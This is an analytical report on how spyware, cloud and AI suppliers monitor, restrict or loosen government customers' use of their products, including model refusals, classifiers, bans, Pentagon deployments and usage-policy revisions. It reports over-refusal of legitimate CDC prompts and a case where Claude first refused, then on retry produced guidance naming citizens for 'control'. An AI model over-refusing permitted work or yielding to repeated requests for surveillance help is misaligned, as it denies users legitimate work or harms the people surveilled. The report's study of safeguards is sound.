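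Cellebrite responded differently to later allegations. In early 2026 Citizen Lab reported that authorities in Jordan and Kenya had used the company's tools on phones seized from activists. A spokesman told TechCrunch that Cellebrite does not respond to speculation, and invited organisations with specific evidence to share it, but the company would not commit to an investigation. Citizen Lab had relied on traces left on the phones, much as Amnesty had in Serbia, so the quality of the evidence doesn't obviously explain the difference.

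### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's case is closer to that of an AI developer, because the company sold general-purpose computing and ran it on its own machines. On 6 August 2025 Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their investigation, conducted jointly with +972 Magazine and Local Call, found that the unit was collecting the calls of ordinary people in Gaza and the West Bank on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

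Microsoft had already announced in May 2025, after earlier press reports and employee protests, that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. But the calls were on Microsoft's servers, and the review did not uncover them. One reason may be that Microsoft was looking for evidence of harm to people in Gaza rather than for mass surveillance using Azure.

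After the August report, Microsoft commissioned a second review with an outside law firm. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft said it had not read the ministry's stored content, in keeping with its privacy commitments to customers. It had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages.

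A supplier that promises not to read its customers' data still knows roughly how much storage each customer buys, where that storage is, and which services process the data. Those records were enough to justify a suspension once journalists had told Microsoft what to look for. A supplier is less likely to detect misuse from such records alone, because a huge store of intercepted calls can look much like a huge store of any other data.

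Microsoft disabled some subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI services. It left the ministry's other services in place, and Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. Critics wanted Microsoft to end its military contracts altogether. Because a use restriction prohibits a purpose rather than a customer, a narrow suspension is easier to defend than a full cutoff. But it depends on the company knowing which of the customer's other accounts serve the same purpose.

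The decision came seven weeks after the first report, which gave the unit time to prepare. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its involvement but not the surveillance. The company did not disclose what the suspension cost, and it kept the rest of the ministry's business.

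### A contract written to prevent suspension

Amazon and Google have reportedly given up the power that Microsoft used. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Davies and Abraham described its terms in October 2025, using leaked Israeli finance ministry documents and interviews with people familiar with the negotiations.

According to their report, the companies may not suspend or restrict the Israeli government's access, even if they conclude it has broken their terms of service. Israeli bodies may use the services for anything Israeli law permits, with narrow exceptions such as infringing copyright. A company that cut off access would face financial penalties and legal action for breach of contract. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they expected employees, shareholders or foreign courts to press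 the companies to withdraw.

The contract also reportedly provides that if a foreign court made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would send Israel a payment based on the telephone code of the court's country. An Italian order, for example, would mean a payment of 3,900 shekels, because Italy's code is 39.

Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Amazon said that it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties in binding orders. Google has long maintained that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy apply to Nimbus, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. These replies leave open whether Google can suspend a customer for misuse, because mass surveillance could breach the policy while the contract prevented Google from acting on the breach. To rebut the report, Google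 would need to say that it can still suspend an Israeli agency for violating the policy, or publish the clause.

If the report is accurate, Nimbus goes further than an ordinary all-lawful-uses clause, which widens what the customer may do but can still let the supplier act on a breach. Google and Amazon could still physically switch off the service, but they would have to pay for doing so. The contract can also weaken competitors' restrictions, because a customer that can move its data to a supplier with no right to suspend service has less to fear from a supplier that kept that right. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and the Guardian's sources said its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands.

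### Would the suppliers have acted without exposure?

| | Paragon in Italy | Cellebrite in Serbia | Microsoft in Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the misuse | WhatsApp | Amnesty International | Journalists |
| What the supplier could check | Nothing without the customer's consent | Not disclosed | Its own business records |
| What it stopped | New targets, then the contracts | Use by unnamed customers | Some services of one military unit |
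| Time from publication | Five days to ten weeks, depending on the account | About two months | Seven weeks |
| Cost to the supplier | Confidential | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Customer's substitute | Unknown | Other spyware remained in use | Reportedly Amazon's cloud |

In all three cases, outsiders found the misuse, and the supplier acted only after they had published it or warned the victims. The supplier then decided for itself how much access to cut off and how much to explain. The three suspensions did little for people whose data the customer already held. For *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, Rijtano (2026) interviewed spyware victims in five European countries and found that only the Greek case had led to a criminal conviction. Victims in Spain and Hungary said the authorities had cited national security to refuse them even basic information.

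Three cases can't show that suppliers never act on their own, partly because the known suspensions are bound to be mostly those that followed publicity. A supplier that drops a ministry after an internal review has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the ministry won't announce it either.

There is little evidence of companies cutting off customers on their own initiative. NSO claims to have dropped licensed customers after its own checks, though this is unverified. Cellebrite left Hong Kong and China but attributed its departure to American export rules.

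WhatsApp detected Paragon's Graphite spyware through its own monitoring, without relying on journalists. But WhatsApp was protecting its users and had no contract with the Italian agencies to lose. Paragon would have had to look for the same evidence against its own paying clients, in logs it had agreed to leave on their servers.

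## Monitoring and refusal built into AI systems

Unlike Paragon, an AI developer that runs its own model can check how a customer uses it without the customer's permission. Every request reaches the developer's servers, where the model can refuse it, a filter can block it, and staff can review the account behind it. The developer can also cut off the customer's access. How many of these safeguards the developer keeps depends mostly on who controls the servers.

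### Training a model to refuse

Developers build the first safeguard into the model. According to Klyman, they filter some prohibited material out of the training data, then use human feedback to make the model more likely to decline requests that violate their use policies. The model can then refuse such requests without human supervision, on any computer that runs it.

Refusals work best on plainly objectionable requests. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly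 malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when each request looked harmless on its own.

A model has difficulty enforcing a use restriction because the restriction concerns the purpose behind a request, while the model judges the request itself. Claude refused when two Iranian security units asked it outright to profile people or write propaganda, but it agreed to many of their requests for surveillance software. A model may also give in after refusing. In one Chinese case, Claude declined to compile a police report on potential troublemakers, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

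Models also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Government customers therefore have a fair reason to ask for a version that refuses less, and the developer can train one. Anyone with a model's weights can also train away its refusals without asking the developer.

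### Classifiers

A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that scores requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. It can block a request immediately or flag it for human review. Developers can respond to a new kind of misuse faster by adding or updating a classifier than by retraining the model. Anthropic recently launched classifiers to detect explosives and weapons development, after its investigators found people using Claude to write missile guidance and drone software.

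Like the model, a classifier can only infer the purpose of a request, so tightening it to catch more secret police forces would also block more fraud investigators at banks. A classifier is also of little use to the developer without its results, and whoever runs the servers decides whether to share them and can switch the classifier off.

### Account review and bans

Investigators can review many sessions and linked accounts together, so they may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. They work more slowly than a classifier, so the customer may already have much of what it wanted by the time they act.

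Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and could produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering. But the intelligence service ran the finished platform on its own machines with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect the surveillance.

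In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The system was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the system's later stages on real targets. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to the two Iranian units.

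These bans are good evidence that Anthropic enforces its surveillance rule against some state users. They are weaker evidence that the rule would survive commercial pressure, because Anthropic probably lost very little revenue from one Malian subscription or from accounts in countries where it doesn't offer its service.

### What the threat reports leave out

Developers have published a good deal about the misuse they catch. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 times, or about one in ten, compared with one in 35 a year earlier.

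The growth in bans could reflect more misuse, better detection, or a wave of automated sign-ups. Anthropic may also have started counting more kinds of violations. In August 2025 it described enforcement against users who broke its usage policy, but on the later pages it also mentions breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The higher success rate on appeal might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

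The number of bans doesn't show how much misuse a developer misses. A developer that bans 100 surveillance operations may have had 110 on its platform, or 10,000. Anthropic's published case studies don't show this either, because the company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical.

The known cases probably also overrepresent careless users, since users who keep revealing details out of their chats leave investigators less to find. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. One user in Anthropic's cases disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

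Developers also rely on one another. A lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign through a tip from OpenAI. Sharing leads is sensible because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, an operator may use different models for different parts of the work. Each developer then sees only a fragment, which may look innocent.

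A list of successful investigations doesn't give a developer's detection rate, but there are two ways to estimate it. Outside testers could imitate prohibited uses on ordinary accounts and count how many the developer caught. Researchers could also compare the developer's record with what outsiders find. For example, if journalists and other companies independently uncovered 20 surveillance operations on a platform, and the developer had already caught 12 of them, it would seem to catch about 60% of the operations that outsiders can find, though perhaps fewer of the well-hidden ones.

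### Four ways to deploy a model

The developer has all of these safeguards on a public cloud service and can change them at any time. It may lose some or all of them once a government or an outside company runs the model.

**A government service with the developer's safeguards.** OpenAI says that under its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, the model runs only in the cloud, even for classified work, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. It says it runs and updates its own classifiers, which will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It also says that security-cleared engineers help the government use the model and that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

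If this description is accurate, OpenAI can enforce its restrictions in ways that a contract alone would not allow. But OpenAI may not control the cloud where the model runs. An earlier product, ChatGPT Gov, can run in Microsoft's cloud for government customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A developer could supply a model to such a service without being able to read the requests. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether its staff can read the Pentagon's requests, how many they would review, or what happens when a classifier flags one.

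"Verify" also overstates what a classifier can do. A classifier might detect an analyst's request for a list of phones near a demonstration, but it can't determine whether the owners are Americans if the records don't show it, or what the analyst does with the list afterwards.

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only deployment would keep OpenAI's model off a drone, but people could still use the model to develop the drone. Anthropic's investigators found Russian freelancers using Claude, through its hosted service, to write software for a drone swarm in which a small onboard model could choose targets and order detonation. OpenAI's red line covers directing autonomous weapons, so helping to write their software might not break it.

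OpenAI is the only source for most of its account. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not verify its claims. The publication later sued for the records. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of Pentagon documents on four AI developers, many of them heavily redacted. The documents include one contract that reflects OpenAI's classified deployment.

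*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a separate paper signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a document with the same version number as the released one. A government lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

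The documents show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, which OpenAI doesn't dispute, but not that OpenAI agreed to this. Even if it did, a low refusal rate wouldn't necessarily mean giving up the red lines, since an air force couldn't use a model that refused every request mentioning a missile. The phrase is worrying because it makes no exception for the prohibited uses.

The Pentagon also uses OpenAI's technology for unclassified tasks. It approved a ChatGPT product for them in August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) puts the number of people on the Pentagon's AI platform at 3 million. At that scale, staff could review only a small share of requests, and classifiers would have to do most of the monitoring.

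**A classified network run by others.** The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Claude Gov's safeguards. The court issued the order in August in Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk.

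The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

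Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon. The model doesn't change on its own, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before approving. Anthropic could train a future version to refuse more requests, but the Pentagon could decline to install it.

These facts come largely from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in persuading the court that it couldn't interfere with military systems, and it made the same argument to an appeals court in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The declaration is still better evidence than a company announcement, because the Pentagon runs the systems and had strong reason to expose a false claim, yet offered no evidence against this one. The Pentagon also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing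 in its own argument.

The findings also support OpenAI's February criticism that other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic was publicly firmer than OpenAI about what the contract should forbid, but it could not itself have detected a breach on Claude Gov.

**Downloaded weights.** Developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect or remedy a breach, as Chae and colleagues note.

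Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that the army was not authorised to use its models. But Meta couldn't take back a model the researchers had already copied, and any legal claim would have been hampered by the weaknesses of open-weight licences and the difficulty of suing a foreign army.

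In a more recent case, Anthropic banned a Chinese defence researcher, whom it linked to the same academy, for using Claude to build software that ranked air-defence targets, including 12 in Taiwan. But the researcher had also connected the software to another model, which ran on an internal network and which Anthropic had no control over.

A banned user who switches to downloaded weights loses more capability on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared its own models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When the models inferred where people lived from a week of their social media posts, Kimi K3's median error was 26 km, against 20 km for the best Claude model. But when they wrote guidance software for a simulated drone, the drone hit a parked car on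 15% of launches with Kimi K3's code and 80% with Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic ran these tests itself and competes with Moonshot, but the results suggest that a ban would hinder a weapons developer more than a police force tracking dissidents.

| | Public cloud service | OpenAI's Pentagon service | Claude Gov | Downloaded Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor requests | The developer | OpenAI's classifiers, by its account | The Pentagon and its contractors | Whoever runs the model |
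| Who can block a request | The developer | OpenAI, by its account | The Pentagon, though trained refusals may remain | Whoever runs the model |
| Can the developer cut off access? | Yes | It claims a right to terminate, but describes no switch | Not remotely | No |
| Main evidence | Developers' own case reports | Company statements and short contract extracts | Sworn testimony that the government did not rebut | Press reports and Meta's response |

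### Why customers distrust these safeguards

Any safeguard that can block a forbidden use can also block a permitted one by mistake. Most customers can tolerate a mistaken ban that the developer reverses on appeal, but a military unit under attack can't wait for an appeal if a classifier wrongly blocks its request.

The Pentagon feared deliberate interference as well as mistakes. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a memo supporting the company's designation as a supply chain risk. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

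Anthropic answered the charge that it could sabotage an operation by saying that it had no access to the deployed model. This was a strong answer, but it also meant that Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to observe the company's two restrictions. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Testing reduces that risk, but no supplier can remove it, because whoever trains the next model could corrupt it.

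Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which claims much more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI can update its classifiers during the contract, so in principle it has more opportunity to interrupt the military's work. Perhaps the Pentagon trusts OpenAI not to do so, particularly because the published contract wording leaves most disputed uses to the government's judgement. Or OpenAI's control may be narrower than its announcement suggests.

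A developer could ask for the ability to detect misuse but not to interrupt operations. Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, and if Anthropic or an independent auditor received those scores, either could learn of a possible breach. The Pentagon would still have to let an outsider learn something about classified work, and the outsider would find out about unlawful surveillance only after it had begun.

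## How commercial pressure loosens restrictions

Contracts and classifiers enforce whatever rule the developer has at the time, and the developer can usually change that rule instead of breaking it. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each relaxed a restriction that stood in the way of military work, and Anthropic wrote exceptions for intelligence agencies. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) describes developers revising their policies, or making exceptions to them, to remove obstacles to defence contracts.

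### Deleted wording at OpenAI and Google

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy banned using the service to "harm yourself or others". It kept weapons as an example but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it widely known.

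The company gave two reasons. A spokesperson first told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, the company said it also wanted to pursue certain national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Army Technology, OpenAI said the old word "military" had left it unclear whether the policy allowed such work.

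That complaint is fair, because the DARPA project was meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and there is no obvious safety reason to prohibit that. But OpenAI changed the rule to fit work it had already begun with DARPA. It could have exempted defensive cybersecurity by name. Deleting the whole phrase instead allowed supply, planning and intelligence work for combat units, as long as nobody used the model to develop or use a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that it was disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

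Within days of the change, Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could let OpenAI into the lucrative defence market. Just over two years later, the company signed its Pentagon agreement, which allows use for all lawful purposes, with the exceptions discussed earlier.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed a list headed "Applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. The list dated from 2018 and restricted Google's own conduct, not its customers'. It covered weapons, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January. In the replacement text, quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". An employee could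 have checked a proposed contract against the old list by asking whether the product was a weapon. The new text requires a judgment about whether the oversight is appropriate, which Google's management makes.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change by pointing to global competition over AI. They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. This explains why Google might build weapons for a democratic ally, but not why it dropped the pledge on surveillance, which covered only surveillance that breaches international norms. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Google's announcement barely mentioned the deletions and used vague language.

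Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) stressed that Google dropped the pledge a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. But Google's attitude had been shifting for years. Markey's letter cites a November 2021 Wired article about the company's renewed interest in working for the Pentagon, the customer that had prompted the pledge. The pledge stayed on Google's website for more than six and a half years, and for roughly half that time the company was already moving back towards the Pentagon.

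### Exceptions for chosen customers

Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models forbade work related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", as NDTV quotes it. In November 2024 Meta kept the rule but exempted US defence agencies and their contractors, and equivalent agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision to allow military use of Llama without mentioning that Meta's policy had forbidden it. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could repair planes faster. Scale AI was adapting it for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is clearly military work. Clegg justified the decision by arguing that the United States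 and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard.

Meta could have made the better argument that its ban mainly restrained organisations that obey licences, including American contractors, since it had not stopped Chinese military researchers from adapting Llama. But this argument would justify dropping almost any restriction on an open-weight model.

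Meta's exception also depends on the customer rather than the use. Clegg's announcement mentions responsible use and international law but lists no uses that remain off limits to the exempt agencies.

Anthropic defined its exceptions by purpose. In 2024, it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats could respond. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at the risk level Anthropic then assigned to its existing models.

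These exceptions later grew to include offensive cyber operations on Claude Gov. Few readers of the 2024 announcement would have expected this, though Anthropic could answer that a lawful military operation isn't "malicious". Readers had no warning from the public policy, whose clause on government contracts is worded identically in the June 2024 and November 2026 versions.

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that both companies reached many of their government customers through contractors that could handle the security and procurement requirements. Selling through a contractor can separate a developer from the users its restrictions are meant to bind. Even while OpenAI banned military use, its partner Microsoft, a major defence contractor, resold OpenAI's tools. But a developer can still bind those users by contract. Anthropic's terms for agencies that buy through a reseller bind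 the agency and its users to the usage policy. The terms also require the agency to answer reasonable requests for information about its use, although an agency would probably refuse if the work were classified.

A company or its customer can also loosen a restriction by reinterpreting a word in it. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces an exercise in which Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, read OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract as an "evil" government lawyer would. In that role, he argued that "tracking" implies persistence and a particular target, so a single query for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would not be tracking. Carson himself thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

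### What happened to the face recognition promises

Technology companies had made similar promises about face recognition, long enough ago to see how they turned out. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass a law.

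After Congress didn't act, Amazon extended its moratorium on police face matching in May 2021 until further notice, though it could have let the pause lapse. The extended moratorium covered only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, not searches for missing people. Keeping it cost Amazon little, because police face matching was a tiny part of its cloud business.

IBM's withdrawal sounded more permanent, but it covered only "general-purpose" face recognition. In 2023 the company won a contract worth about £55 million to supply the British Home Office with a biometric system that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that this was neither general-purpose face recognition nor mass surveillance. That may be accurate, but few people who heard the 2020 announcement would have guessed that it allowed IBM to supply a police database.

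Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop drones armed with Tasers for schools, although a majority of the board had opposed even a small trial of such drones. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

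Axon's restraint on body cameras lasted about six years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of its cameras with face recognition in December 2025. The board could embarrass Axon but not veto its decisions, and most of its members had given up their influence when they resigned over the drones. Axon also had more to lose than Amazon because it sells mainly to police forces, and a competitor that offered face recognition could take its core customers.

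### Employees and consumers

Employee pressure had its best-known success over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published AI principles, which it cut back in 2025.

In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI tried again with an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The signatories asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them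 from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. But OpenAI had already agreed its Pentagon deal on 27 February. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy.

Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that Google staff sent their chief executive a separate letter in April opposing classified military work. About 1,000 people eventually signed it. Google still accepted use for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks.

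Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff why the second campaign failed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said layoffs had weakened workers' position and managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the company's models, said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

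These explanations are plausible, but Google's position had changed as much as its employees'. When Google dropped Maven in 2018, it lost one contract. By April 2026, the government had punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms and Google's main competitors had accepted them, so even a workforce as well organised as the one in 2018 might have lost.

Protesters had somewhat more success with OpenAI. Consumers boycotted ChatGPT while employees objected, and within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". The company then negotiated the March amendment on surveillance but kept the contract. The boycott and the staff objections happened in the same few days, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the amendment.

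A boycott probably works better against OpenAI than against Google, because a subscriber can replace ChatGPT in a minute, whereas leaving Google may mean giving up an email address and a phone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, yet it attracted much less public attention. Public attention also matters to suppliers other than AI laboratories. Microsoft restricted an Israeli military unit's access to its services in 2025 only after a newspaper investigation, although employees had been protesting for months.

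### Investors and corporate structure

Investors have done less to defend restrictions. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling face recognition to governments unless the board found that the technology didn't contribute to human rights violations. It received about 2% of the vote, while a milder proposal for an independent study of the risks received more than a quarter. At Google and Meta, the founders hold enough shares with extra votes to outvote everybody else, so no such proposal could pass without their support.

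The need for investors' money can also draw a company away from its stated principles. In 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei's admission that this would "enrich dictators". Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In the message, he called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on.

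Amodei was at least candid, and the principle is unworkable if taken literally, since it would rule out many ordinary shareholders. The message was also about whose money Anthropic would accept, not what customers could do with Claude. There is no public evidence that Gulf investment loosened a use restriction. That same year, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, Anthropic was angering the Trump administration by refusing to let law enforcement agencies use Claude for surveillance. The risk comes later, because a company that expects to need the same investors again has a reason not to enforce a rule against their governments.

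Some AI developers have unusual corporate structures that are meant to protect them from commercial pressure. OpenAI removed its military ban in January 2024 even though a non-profit controlled it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives the directors legal protection if they turn down a profitable contract, but doesn't require them to do so. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 is consistent with the idea that the structure helps, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that its leaders believed in the limits.

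### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies often defend loosening a rule by saying it was too broad, and sometimes they are right. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade using Claude to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, this would have stopped a charity from using Claude to draft an article in favour of cleaner rivers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reported complaints that the ban obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections, and targeting voters and campaigns.

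One way to judge a loosened restriction is to list the uses it newly permits and check which ones the company's stated reason explains. The company has corrected the rule if the reason covers nearly all of them, but has retreated from it if serious uses are left unexplained.

| Change | Newly permitted uses that the stated reason explains | Uses left over |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Cybersecurity tools for DARPA | Planning, supply and intelligence work for combat units |
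| Meta, November 2024 | Work for US and allied defence agencies | Any use by those agencies that Meta would still consider wrong, since it named none |
| Google, February 2025 | Weapons work for democratic governments | Surveillance that breaches international norms |
| Anthropic on politics, August 2025 | Research, education and open advocacy | Few |

By this test, Anthropic's 2025 change was a correction, while OpenAI and Google went further than their reasons justified. Meta's case is harder to judge, because how much of its change was justified depends on whether one accepts Clegg's argument about American models.

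Anthropic revised its political rules again in November 2026. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rules no longer forbid all targeting of voters with personalised messages. The complaints of 2025 were a good reason for the earlier change, but they were about research, education and writing, so this change needs a separate justification. One possible justification is that campaigns have long sent different leaflets to different voters.

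The test also helps with changes that a company describes as clarifications. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that its new language on police use did not change what it allowed or prohibited. The June 2024 text had banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", apart from back-office tasks and searches for missing people. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), instead bans a list of police uses, such as deciding whom to investigate or arrest, along with any application that impairs civil liberties or human rights. A detective who wants to translate a seized letter no longer needs an exception that covers it, as long as no prohibition does. The practical difference may be small, but Anthropic did more than clarify its policy across these revisions, because it reversed the default.

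Over the same period Anthropic tightened its surveillance rule. The 2024 version prohibited tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. The current version adds movements, online activities and associations to that list, forbids building surveillance tools for others, and applies even to "analysis of previously collected data". A government lawyer might argue that OpenAI's contract allows searches of existing records because they aren't surveillance. Anthropic's wording closes that gap for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes some of the new examples to misuse the company had seen during the year.

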